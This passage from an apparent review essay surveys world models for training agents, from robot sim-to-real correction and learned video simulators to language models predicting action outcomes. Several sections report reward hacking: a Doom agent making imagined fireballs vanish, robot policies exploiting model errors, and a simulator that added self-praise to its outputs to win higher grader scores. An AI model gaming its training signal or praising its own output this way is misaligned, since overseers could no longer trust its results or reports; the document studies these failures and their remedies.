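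A learned correction may make up for terms missing from a simulator when nobody can write them down. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that real recordings reflect effects that no simulator models, even if nobody has measured them directly. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used such recordings to correct a simulator of a humanoid robot. They restarted the simulator from states the real robot had reached and trained a network to adjust the commands until the simulated robot moved as the real one had. If the simulated motors were too strong, for example, the network would learn to weaken the commands. The team then retrained the robot's movement policy in the corrected simulator.

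The first test of the idea used a second simulator in place of the real world. Over a quarter of a second, the error in body position was about 20 millimetres with or without a correction. Over a full second, it was 80.8 millimetres with no correction, 77.6 after fitting preset settings such as mass and motor response, and 37.9 with the learned correction. The quarter-second results alone would not have shown how large the error becomes or how much the learned correction reduces it.

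Collecting the data was much harder on the real robot, a Unitree G1. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded movements, but the fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke. The team settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the ankles, which reduced the error from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick and from 159 to 112 millimetres for a movement that was not in the recordings. ASAP's data came from kicks and jumps, which were about as risky as the performances they were meant to improve, while ANYmal's had come from simple foot movements.

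### Dividing a budget between measurement and randomisation

Time on a real robot is scarce, so designers must decide how much of it to use for measurement and how much uncertainty to leave to randomisation. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this trade-off on a motor-controlled pendulum. A second simulator stood in for reality, with a mass of 2.0 and a rod length of 1.5. The designers' initial guess was 1.0 for both.

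The study varied the number of measurement runs on the "real" pendulum (0, 5, 10, 25 or 50) and the width of the randomisation around the resulting estimate (from none to 50% either way). In each measurement run the motor applied random torques, and the sensor readings contained noise. The study trained ten policies for each of the 25 combinations, 250 in all. Each policy then controlled the "real" pendulum without further training. Scores were negative, and scores closer to zero were better.

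| Measurement runs | Settings used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | Whole plausible range, including the true values | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate alone | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimate alone | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate alone | −337 |

Ten runs achieved nearly all the improvement. The number needed fell to about five when the noise was halved and rose to nearly fifty when it was doubled. Training over the whole plausible range did no better than training on the wrong guess, apparently because a policy trained to work on every pendulum was mediocre on any particular one. Once there were any measurements, randomising around the estimate only lowered the score, by between 165 and 198 points at the widest setting. Wide randomisation helped in one case, when the initial guess was especially far off and there were no measurements.

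The estimates remained rough. Their average distance from the true values fell only from 1.12 to 0.64 after 50 runs, partly because noise introduced a bias into the fit that more runs could not remove. The policies could evidently improve without exact values, although even the best fell short of ideal control.

This test favoured measurement, because the simulator had exactly the right form and only two settings were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to be more useful when a simulator leaves something out. They recommend measuring what can be measured and randomising over the uncertainty that remains. ANYmal's designers did much the same in 2019, when they measured the actuators and randomised the masses of the robot's parts, which they knew only to within about 20%.

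So if a planner's simulator has the right form, a few minutes of well-chosen measurement can replace thousands of full attempts. Measuring beforehand would help much less if the conditions that decide the outcome arose only once the plan was under way. For example, if the robot could reach the far end of the table only by pushing the block there, it could not test the oil before the push.

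## Agents trained inside a model learned from recordings

Engineers wrote most of the simulators described so far and used measurements to correct them. A world model can instead be learned entirely from recordings, and an agent can practise inside it without using the real system. What the agent can learn depends heavily on the recordings, because the model has to extrapolate to anything they do not show.

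### The monsters that stopped firing

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, tested the idea on a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the player can only dodge left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played by an agent that moved at random. They used the recordings to train a network that predicts a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player dies. Then they trained a new agent entirely inside the network's simulation of the game.

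In early runs, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. It could also make a fireball disappear as it formed by moving in a particular way, which no player can do in the real game. The agent's inputs included the network's internal memory, so it had access to the workings of the imagined game as well as its pictures. The training search kept whatever raised the agent's score, and this trick raised it a lot.

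Ha and Schmidhuber made the trick harder to use by adding randomness. For each moment the network predicts a range of possible next frames and draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At a low temperature the network nearly always picks the likeliest outcome, and at a high temperature it picks unlikely ones more often. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

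| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Agent moving at random | – | 210 |

At 0.10 the agent did not need a trick, because the imagined monsters never fired whatever it did. This was presumably because, at any given moment, a monster is less likely to fire than not. The agent learned nothing about dodging and did slightly worse in the real game than an agent moving at random.

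Adding more noise brought the fireballs back. It also made the model respond less predictably to the agent's movements, so tricks that depended on steering the model into one exact state often failed. Domain randomisation helps prevent such tricks for much the same reason. With the noise set to 1.15, the imagined game was harder than the real one, with fireballs on erratic paths, and the agent scored higher in reality than in training. At 1.30, the imagined game was so hard that the agent learned less, although it played more cautiously and its results varied less.

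The imagined score fell as the temperature rose, so only tests in the real game could identify 1.15 as the best setting. The recordings could at least have ruled out 0.10. The random agent had survived for about 210 steps on average, and running it in a model where nobody fires would have shown that something was wrong. The same check might well have missed the disappearing fireballs, because an agent moving at random would seldom make the movements that made them disappear.

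### How a small error grows

Even without an agent that exploits the model, errors build up over a rollout. Suppose a single prediction is wrong by at most ε when it starts from a correct state. From the second step on, the model starts from its own slightly wrong prediction. Let *L* be the sensitivity, meaning the most by which one step can multiply a difference between two starting states. Each new error is then at most *L* times the old one plus a fresh ε:

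*e*ₜ₊₁ ≤ *L* *e*ₜ + ε.

If the first state is correct, the error after *H* steps is at most

ε(1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*ᴴ⁻¹) = ε(*L*ᴴ − 1)/(*L* − 1),

or simply ε*H* when *L* is exactly 1. With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| Steps | *L* = 0.9 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,378 |

A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl has a sensitivity below 1, because it ends up in nearly the same place wherever it starts, so old errors fade. On a ridge, the sensitivity is above 1, since a tiny difference in starting position decides which side the marble rolls down. A better model helps surprisingly little on the ridge. With *L* = 1.1, halving ε adds only about seven steps before the limit reaches the same size.

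These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. But the formula applies only if ε bounds the model's error in every state the rollout reaches. Designers usually measure ε on recordings, and an agent in training may reach states that no recording covers, where a single prediction could be off by far more than ε.

Long rollouts can still work well if the policy reacts to what happens in them. Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2024), in *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates*, used a standard problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. They trained a small model on 20,000 steps of random pushes, which dropped the pole after 22 steps on average. The predicted pole drifted away from the real one when the pushes were fixed in advance, and no model stayed close for hundreds of steps. But the gap stayed small for every model except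 the crudest when a policy chose each push based on where the pole was.

A policy that reacts can lower *L* in the formula. If the imagined pole leans a little too far, the policy pushes it back towards upright, as it would the real pole, so the difference between the two shrinks.

Wissmann and colleagues also used rollouts of 1,000 steps to estimate a policy's value, which is the total reward it will earn from a given state, with later rewards counting for less. The typical error was 3.9 on a scale that runs to about 100, compared with 26.1 for a standard method that used the same recordings without a model. When the researchers used such rollouts to train policies, the share of training rounds that produced a perfect policy rose from 3.8% to 23.3%.

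Four numbers describe the cart and pole completely, so the model has few ways to be wrong. The Doom agent also reacted to every frame, but its reactions led it towards the model's errors. Feedback seems to protect a rollout when the policy's corrections would work equally well in reality, but a movement that makes an imagined fireball disappear would not.

### Three remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to keep rollouts short and start each one from a recorded state. With *L* = 1.1, the error is at most 0.06 after five steps, compared with 11.6 after fifty. Short rollouts leave out the later consequences of an action, so the agent needs a separate estimate of how good the last simulated state is, and that estimate can also be wrong.

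Another approach is to train several models on the same recordings, each from different random starting weights, and compare their predictions. Where the predictions of this group, known as an ensemble, differ, the recordings probably contain too little information to determine what would happen, and the planner can give a lower score to any plan that leads there. But all the models can make the same wrong prediction. If every recording of the sliding block stops short of the oil, they may all predict a clean table where the oil is. Ha and Schmidhuber write of an earlier system that estimated its own uncertainty that such estimates help to some extent but do not fully solve the problem.

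Designers can also penalise an agent for departing from the behaviour in the recordings, where the model is most accurate. The penalty discourages the agent from exploiting the model's errors, but a strong penalty also makes it hard to find good plans unlike any in the recordings. Weakening the penalty would make such plans easier to find, but they would be hard to trust.

### Diamonds without playing the game

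Recordings of random play were enough for Doom because the scene is simple. Ha and Schmidhuber expected harder tasks to need several rounds of recording, since an agent can reach some parts of a world only after it has gained some skill. Recordings of skilled people can avoid the need for these repeated rounds. The video game Minecraft is a good test because finding a diamond requires gathering wood, making a series of better tools and digging deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or roughly 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

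Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent named Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players, with no access to the game itself. The training had three stages:

1. A world model learned to predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The agent learned to copy the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as collecting materials or making a tool, and to predict when a task was complete.
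3. The agent practised in rollouts that started from recorded moments. It earned reward for completing tasks in the imagined game and paid a penalty for straying too far from the copied behaviour.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 real 60-minute games, each in a new random world, and gave it the intermediate tasks in a fixed order. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained diamonds in 0.7%, or about seven games. Practice in the model helped most at the hardest stages. Earlier agents had found diamonds, but only with practice in the game itself. The best comparison agent, which adapted a large pretrained model to copy the same players, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games and found no diamonds.

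The agent did no trial and error in Minecraft itself, but it benefited from that of human players, who had already discovered how to make each tool. It first learned the steps by copying the players, and practice in the model then made it faster and more reliable at them.

In another experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video of Minecraft's ordinary landscape and two stranger regions, an underworld of lava and a dark place with black towers. They supplied the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the ordinary landscape. In the two stranger regions, the model still gained 76% of the benefit that a complete record of actions would have given, on one measure of picture accuracy. In an earlier trial without any video of the underworld, the model's predictions there were poor. So a model can learn about a place from video without a record of the players' actions, but it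 apparently needs video of that place.

The model's memory reached back only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model for robot arms that stays stable for more than ten minutes on a single consumer graphics card. In the paper's comparisons on robot tasks, this model's long predictions were more realistic than those of Dreamer 4's model.

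### Ranking robot policies in a video model

A model of this kind learns from video of real robots, so nobody has to specify the friction of a towel or the shape of a banana. It receives the current camera images and the arm's next movements, and produces the images that should follow. A policy uses those images to choose the arm's next movements, which go back into the model, and the cycle repeats.

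Researchers can already use such models to distinguish good policies from bad ones. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted Google's video model Veo to a two-armed robot. They used it to evaluate eight policies on five tasks and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. The team also edited the opening images to change the scene. The model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would hurt performance more than a new background, and that a new background would hurt it more than extra clutter.

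The edited scenes also revealed some dangerous behaviour. Told to grab a red block quickly, the imagined robot moved its gripper into a person's hand. Told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Rehearsal had let people discover these dangers in the policy without risking injury.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) found even closer agreement. They took the opening camera images from real test runs in RoboArena, a large benchmark for robot policies, and ran eight policies from those images inside a learned model for 30 seconds at a time. A language model scored each run from 0 to 5. Over 4,186 simulated runs, the policies' scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores on the real-world RoboArena leaderboard. The full evaluation took about 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

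Part of this accuracy may come from the scoring. Objects in the imagined runs sometimes vanish or change shape, and Jeon and colleagues told the language model to watch for such faults and give credit for progress made before they appeared. A policy therefore did not lose all credit when an object it was carrying vanished because of an error in the learned model.

Errors that affect all the policies alike also do little harm to a ranking. If objects slip from the gripper too often in the model, every policy scores too low, but the best one probably still comes first. This may be why the Veo model ranked the policies correctly even though it underestimated their success rates.

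Errors that depend on what a policy does are more serious, and training on ordinary robot recordings makes them more likely. Most of these recordings come from people demonstrating a task successfully, so a model trained on them sees few failures. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that such a model often showed a success where the real robot had failed. The team instead collected data by letting a robot play with objects for up to eight hours at a time, sometimes overnight and unattended. One AI model suggested tasks, such as stacking a block or dragging a towel, and another attempted them, often clumsily, so the recordings contained many slips, collisions and missed grasps.

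A model trained on 30 hours of this play predicted the success rates of 18 policies with a correlation of 0.877. Some of the shortfall from 1 must be due to chance, because each policy had only 20 real trials. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured rate over 20 trials will typically be off by about 11 percentage points.

Testing the models only on successful runs would have revealed little difference between them. With six hours of training data each, the model trained on demonstrations had an average picture error of 0.084 on successful runs, and the model trained on play had 0.082. On missed grasps, the errors were 0.080 and 0.066, respectively. The demonstrations lacked examples of failure, and the robot had to make mistakes to provide them.

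### Optimising a policy in the same kind of model

Unlike ranking, which leaves policies unchanged, training changes them thousands of times and keeps the changes that raise the score the model predicts, so the optimiser's curse applies at every step. It also moves the policy towards actions that the recordings cover poorly.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *WoVR* of a grasp that succeeded in the learned model but failed in reality. They also tracked a policy during training in a learned model of LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that stood in for reality. The policy's success rate in the learned model could keep rising while its rate in LIBERO lagged behind. Yin and colleagues saw the problem on a real robot. A policy trained in the model based on demonstrations began to exploit failures that the model showed as successes, and its real success rate fell.

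Jiang and colleagues used two main safeguards. They started some rollouts shortly before the point where the policy usually failed, so the model did not have to generate a long approach first. After one round of training, they also recorded new runs with the improved policy and used them to update the model.

Updating the model with runs of the improved policy helped more than adding the same number of runs of the original policy. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, a policy trained in a model built from 1,500 runs of the original policy succeeded 75.8% of the time on average. Adding 1,000 more runs of the original policy raised this to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 runs of the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. Without the late starts, the average was 79.7%.

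Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead trained a separate network to judge how far each piece of imagined video could be trusted. It gives an unreliability score *u* between 0 and 1, which reduces the reward:

reward used in training = (1 − α*u*) × reward in the model.

The designers choose α. If the model shows a success worth 1 but *u* is 0.8, the policy receives 0.76 when α is 0.3 and only 0.2 when α is 1. The best α differed between groups of tasks, and the team found it by trying several values. The team also compared the network's scores with human judgements of 50 clips, using a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The network scored 0.94. A standard measure of image quality scored 0.31, so a sharp picture did not indicate that a clip was correct.

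With these safeguards, training in a model improved policies on real robots. Jiang and colleagues used Franka and Piper arms, and *HaWMPO* used a G1 robot.

| Robot and tasks | Success before | Success after training in the model | Real trials of each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka: banana, bread, drawer | 51.1% | 80.0% | 90 |
| Piper: towel, cube, tomato | 15.5% | 28.9% | 90 |
| Piper, same tasks, better starting policy | 34.4% | 56.7% | 90 |
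| G1: tissue, headphones | 67.5% | 80.0% | 40 |

The gain on the Franka arm is much too large to be luck, but the G1's improvement from 27 to 32 successes in 40 trials could easily be chance, and the team calls the evidence preliminary.

The strongest evidence for rehearsal comes from a comparison in LIBERO, where Jiang and colleagues gave two methods the same budget of 2,500 runs per group of tasks. A policy that learned directly from its runs by trial and error raised its success rate from 40.5% to 44.6%. A policy that practised inside a world model, which was built and updated using the runs, reached 69.5%. The world model still needed real experience, as any world model does, but it produced about seven times as much improvement from the same number of runs.

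People can also demonstrate tasks for a robot inside a world model. Wang and colleagues had human operators steer a simulated robot through tasks, then trained policies to copy them. These policies did about as well on the real robot as policies trained on the same number of real demonstrations. The operators tried to do the task as they would with a real arm and were not rewarded for finding the model's mistakes, which may explain why this use of the model seems safer than letting a policy search for a high score.

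Yin and colleagues noticed that some policies earned reward in the model by doing nonsensical things but still worked well on the real robot. They suggest that the situations that triggered this behavior never arose in reality, so the policies used only the useful part of what they had learned. Training in their better model raised real-world success rates by up to 65%, starting from policies that had seen at most ten demonstrations.

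The gains did not last if training went on too long. Small errors in the model's predictions of depth or contact changed which attempts succeeded, and the policy gradually came to specialise in attempts that succeeded only in the model. Its score in the model kept improving while its score on the real robot fell. Yin and colleagues recommend keeping the policy close to its starting point, or testing it on the real robot during training and stopping when the results get worse. They ran 20 real trials of the task at each stage they tested.

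## Language models asked to predict what an action will do

Each world model in the previous section learned about one game or robot from recordings of it. A language model starts with broader knowledge because its training text includes many descriptions of what happens when someone presses a button, opens a file or leaves a pan on the stove. It can therefore make reasonable predictions in many settings without recordings of them.

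To use a language model as a simulator, a designer gives it a state and an action in text and asks for the next state. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of the field, call this a text world model. Here are two examples, one in the style of a text game about household chores and one from a phone:

| State | Action | Predicted next state |
|---|---|---|
| You are in the kitchen, facing a closed fridge. | Open the fridge. | The fridge is open. It contains an egg and a lettuce. |
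| The screen shows a product page with a "Buy Now" button. | Tap "Buy Now". | A checkout sheet appears over the page. |

The fridge prediction combines a general rule about how fridges work with a fact about what this one contains. Anyone who knows about fridges can predict that it will open, but predicting that there is an egg inside is a guess unless someone has told the model what the fridge contains.

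An agent can use such predictions to choose its next action. Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R-WoM*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The agent proposes several possible actions.
2. For each one, the language model predicts the next state, and often imagines a few more actions and their results.
3. The model scores each imagined outcome by how much closer it comes to the goal.
4. The agent carries out the action with the best score, observes the real result, and begins again from there.

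### Predicting a single step

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, a 2024 paper, tested GPT-4 on ByteSized32, a collection of small text games. The model had to predict the exact state of the game after each action. The survey by Li and colleagues reports that accuracy was modest whenever something non-trivial changed. Arithmetic was hard for the model, and so were changes the game makes on its own, such as water heating up on a stove. The paper concluded that language models were not yet reliable simulators.

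In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared off-the-shelf models with models trained on real transitions. They tested the models in five text environments and counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the real next state. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was usually the best of seven off-the-shelf models. The trained model in the table is Qwen2.5-7B, which is far smaller.

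| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on real transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (school science) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (an online shop) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to outside software) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

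The training data came from an agent based on GPT-4o, which played 40,000 games in each of the first three environments and 70,000 in WebShop, and from 160,000 recorded calls in StableToolBench. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20,000 games in the three rule-based environments, but it was still rising at 160,000 calls in StableToolBench, where the possible replies are far more varied.

Exact matching is a harsh test because a correct prediction can be worded differently. The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld are also easy to overrate, because there the model received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent could not see, such as the contents of closed drawers. It had learned how the environment responds to actions, but it did not have to work out what was hidden.

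In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained simulators on a much larger scale, using more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web searches and phone screens. The team tested them on 2,170 transitions from real runs. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compared each prediction with the real result and scored it out of 100 for format, facts, consistency, realism and completeness.

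| Model | Trained as a simulator? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, large | Yes | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 56.6 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, small | Yes | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5, large | No | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.5, small | No | 47.7 |

Training helped the small model most, and it made the large one as good as the best off-the-shelf model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may well do better.

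The scores varied more between environments than between the leading models. The best score was 70.1 for calls to software tools and 68.5 for programming tasks, but only 37.8 for web searches. A model can often predict a program's output by reasoning through the code, but it can't deduce the current contents of a changing website. Models also scored lowest on factual accuracy among the five graded qualities.

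Training the simulator against a grader led to a form of model exploitation. The simulator began adding remarks to its predictions that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, because the grader gave higher marks to predictions that included self-praise. The Qwen Team reduced the problem by checking some predictions with ordinary programs and requiring exact matches wherever a result was fully determined.

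### From one step to a whole plan

A planner that rehearses a long task must predict more than one step. Mei and colleagues tested three off-the-shelf models on tasks from websites and desktop software. The models picked the real next state from two candidates 77% to 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they had to write out the whole procedure for a task, only 50% to 65% of their plans agreed with the software's own tutorials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged the plans, was also one of the three models tested and had the highest score.

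This drop seems to have come mainly from the models' ignorance of the particular software, although it is often attributed to errors piling up over many steps. Writing a plan is also much harder than choosing between two answers. When the models could read a relevant tutorial, 85% to 95% of their plans were right. In a task that involved inserting a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document, an agent without the tutorial lost track of the cursor and got stuck, while an agent with it used the "Insert Image" command. The model did not have to experiment because someone else had already found out how the program works and written it down.

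Errors do accumulate over a rollout, however. The previous section described how a numerical error grows, but a prediction in text can be treated as either right or wrong. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *H* steps of a rollout are right with probability *p*ᴴ.

| Accuracy per step | Right for all of 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps until the chance falls to about half |
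|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

A simulator that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake. Cutting its error rate by 90% lets it run about ten times as many steps with the same chance.

The formula can greatly understate how well rehearsal works. The trained model's 70.6% accuracy in TextWorld implies that only 3% of ten-step rollouts would be correct at every step. To test directly whether plans made in such rollouts work, Li and colleagues had seven agents attempt tasks inside the trained model, then repeated the same actions in the real environment without letting the agents see the results or change their actions. The table gives average success rates.

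| Environment | Acting in the real environment | Acting in the model | Actions from the model, repeated in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

In TextWorld, more than nine in ten of these blind runs succeeded, so most of the model's "errors" cannot have affected the outcome. Many were probably just differences in wording. Others concern details that no plan depends on. In a command-line task, for example, a simulator may predict process number 42731 when the real computer assigns 18204. The Qwen Team's grader accepts either number because the difference doesn't affect the plan.

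ALFWorld is a strong case for rehearsal, since an agent did almost as well when it worked out its whole plan in the model. Success rates in the model also stayed close to the real ones in rooms and layouts that were not in its training data. But the model was trained on 40,000 recorded games and had a complete list of what was in each room.

In WebShop the model had no such list and had to invent the shop's search results, and about a third of the success was lost. Most of this loss came from not having the real results. For the agent based on GPT-4o, repeated actions succeeded at 56% of its ordinary rate. Starting the rollout with the results of a single real search raised this to nearly 100%.

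The simulator was less reliable for agents that behaved differently from the one in its recordings. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, succeeded in every TextWorld game it played in the simulator, but the same actions worked in only 69% of the real games. Weak agents tend to try odd things that competent ones don't, so the recordings contain few examples of what follows. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues trained one simulator on 4,000 games by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 games by each of four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini. When GPT-4o-mini's actions were repeated in the real environment, they succeeded at 49% of its ordinary rate with the first simulator and 81% with the second. An AI rehearsing a plan that nobody has tried would have the same difficulty, because its actions might not resemble anything in the recordings.

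The formula also assumes that the agent never checks the real state during the task. Most agents observe the real state after each action and plan again from there, which removes the errors in their earlier predictions. If an agent predicts three steps ahead with 99% accuracy per step, each three-step lookahead is entirely correct 97% of the time, however long the task is. Over 69 actions, about two lookaheads will contain an error. The agent can usually see that something went wrong and recover, unless the action was irreversible. But replanning requires the agent to keep acting in the real world and observing the results, so it is partly a return to trial and error.

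The formula is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats errors as independent. A language model that is wrong about how a program works will probably be wrong every time the program comes up. Plans that rely on the program are therefore much less safe than the formula suggests, while plans that avoid it are safer. A search for the best-looking plan may even favour plans that depend on the mistake.

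### Accurate predictions and useful ones

A prediction can be almost entirely right and still lead an agent to the wrong action. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a predicted shop page that closely matches the real one but leaves out the product the agent is looking for. A loosely worded prediction that mentions the product would be more useful. Some researchers therefore grade a simulator by whether an agent would take the same next action after reading its prediction as after seeing the real result.

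Even a perfect simulator may not help an agent that uses it badly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this with nine models that read text and images. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, navigating a house, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct. At each step, an agent could try an action in the copy or carry it out in the environment itself.

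| Model | Share of tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | almost 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Of the nine models, six did worse when they had access to the simulator, one did equally well with or without it, and the two GPT-5 models improved. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but it fell slightly in navigation. Instructing the models to simulate every action before carrying it out lowered the average success rate on all four tasks.

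Agents that consulted the simulator more often also failed more often. The consultations may not have caused the failures, since an agent that is already confused may consult it more. But when Qian and colleagues examined individual cases, they found agents that kept planning without making progress, repeated the same actions, or misread what the simulator showed. Some agents used the simulator only to confirm a guess they had already made, instead of comparing several possibilities. In a separate test with questions about pictures, where a video model supplied the predictions, GPT-5 never used the simulator, and access to it barely changed any model's accuracy.

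Lookahead has raised success rates in other studies, usually where the designers decided how the agent would use it. In WebShop, checking out ends the task and can't be undone. Li and colleagues made agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to four checks allowed, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34%, GPT-5's from 51% to 54% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. Every agent improved, most by only a few percentage points. GPT-4-turbo gained the most, rising from 18% to 33% with two checks, but it reached only 26% with up to 50 checks.

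Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking moves the agent's later behaviour further from what the simulator learned. The optimiser's curse may also play a part, because an agent that keeps checking actions until the simulator predicts success will sometimes choose one only because the prediction was wrong.

Another approach leaves the comparison of outcomes to an ordinary search program. In *TESS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the simulator as short Python functions, two for each type of action. For "open", one function checks whether the action is possible and the other updates the description of the house. The agent explores until it has found every object the task needs, and then the search program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The program can try a great many sequences and keep track of them all, which a language model might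 fail to do.

In VirtualHome, a simulated house, TESS completed 85.1% of familiar types of task, compared with 55.2% for ReAct, a standard method in which the language model reasons and acts one step at a time. With unfamiliar objects, TESS completed 71.4% and ReAct 21.7%. On new types of task, TESS completed 74.7%, about the same as the best comparison method, which could see the whole house from the start. The agent in TESS had already observed where objects were, so the simulator did not have to predict their locations.

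In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) show how much such facts matter. Their agent also had to cross a frozen lake, but it could not see the holes. After each attempt, a language model wrote down short facts that would have helped, such as the position of a hole, and the agent used them in its later simulations. The table shows total reward over 300 steps, averaged over repeated runs.

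| Method | Frozen lake | Household task A | Household task B | Household task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, with neither facts nor lookahead | −265 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Tree-of-Thought, a search without learned facts | −56 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Facts without lookahead | 20 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| Facts and lookahead | 32 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |

Holt and colleagues found that the facts accounted for most of the improvement and that lookahead without them could make the agent worse. On the frozen lake, the agent learned where the holes were by falling into them, and rehearsal then helped it use what it had learned. But the results varied a lot between runs, and the difference on the frozen lake between facts alone and facts with lookahead could be chance.

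### Training agents to look ahead

Practice might help agents use foresight better, but imitating examples is not enough. *Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on examples in which an agent describes what will probably happen, then acts. The model learned to write convincing descriptions of the future that bore little relation to what followed.

They got better results by starting earlier in training, with a large number of recorded tasks that included summaries of what had happened next. In a later stage, the model also stated how confident it was of success and received a reward of

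*I* − (*q* − *I*)²,

where *q* is the stated probability and *I* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. After a failure, a model that had been 90% confident loses 0.81, while one that had been 30% confident loses only 0.09. The reward therefore depends on comparing the forecast with a real outcome. The resulting agents did better at search and mathematics than agents trained in other ways.

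Learning to predict can also help an agent that doesn't simulate anything when it acts. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, trained agents by trial and error and used the same attempts to teach them to predict the next observation. With one standard training method, adding prediction raised a small model's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% in WebShop. The gains were smaller for a larger model. The training gave less weight to unpredictable details, such as random product codes, because trying to learn them wasted effort.

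Agents can practise inside a language model, as robots do inside a video model. The Qwen Team used its large simulator to imitate 4,000 software environments of a kind absent from the simulator's training data. Practice there raised an agent's score on one test of real tasks from 47.9 to 55.0. The same practice with an off-the-shelf simulator produced a score of 47.8, so the quality of the simulator mattered. The benefit also shrank when the simulator lacked a detailed description of the starting state.

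Simulated practice can work better than real practice. An agent that practised searching for information in a simulator scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one that practised with a live search engine. The researchers could instruct the simulator to return incomplete or misleading results. In some of this training, the simulator generated a fictional world, so the agent could not answer questions from memory and had to learn to search. The search skills it learned there still worked on the real web.

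## Simulated customers, users and populations compared with real ones

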